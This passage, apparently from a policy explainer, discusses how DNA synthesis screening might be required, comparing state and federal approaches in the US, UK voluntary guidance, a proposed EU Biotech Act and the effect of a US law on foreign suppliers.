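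Supporters of screening differ over what states should do. The open letter's signatories want states to consider setting their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* welcomes California's effort but prefers a single federal standard, because buyers could get around a patchwork of state laws. It also argues that the standard needs audits and penalties, because without them a legal requirement would achieve little more than a voluntary guideline.

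The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the European Union. Such a proposal binds suppliers only after the European Parliament and the member states adopt it and its rules take effect.

A US law could also affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could give foreign suppliers a reason to screen without a new treaty. They might apply the US standard to all their orders instead of running two systems. But suppliers with no American customers would not have this incentive, and RAND warns that several of its nine measures become less effective if the United States acts alone.
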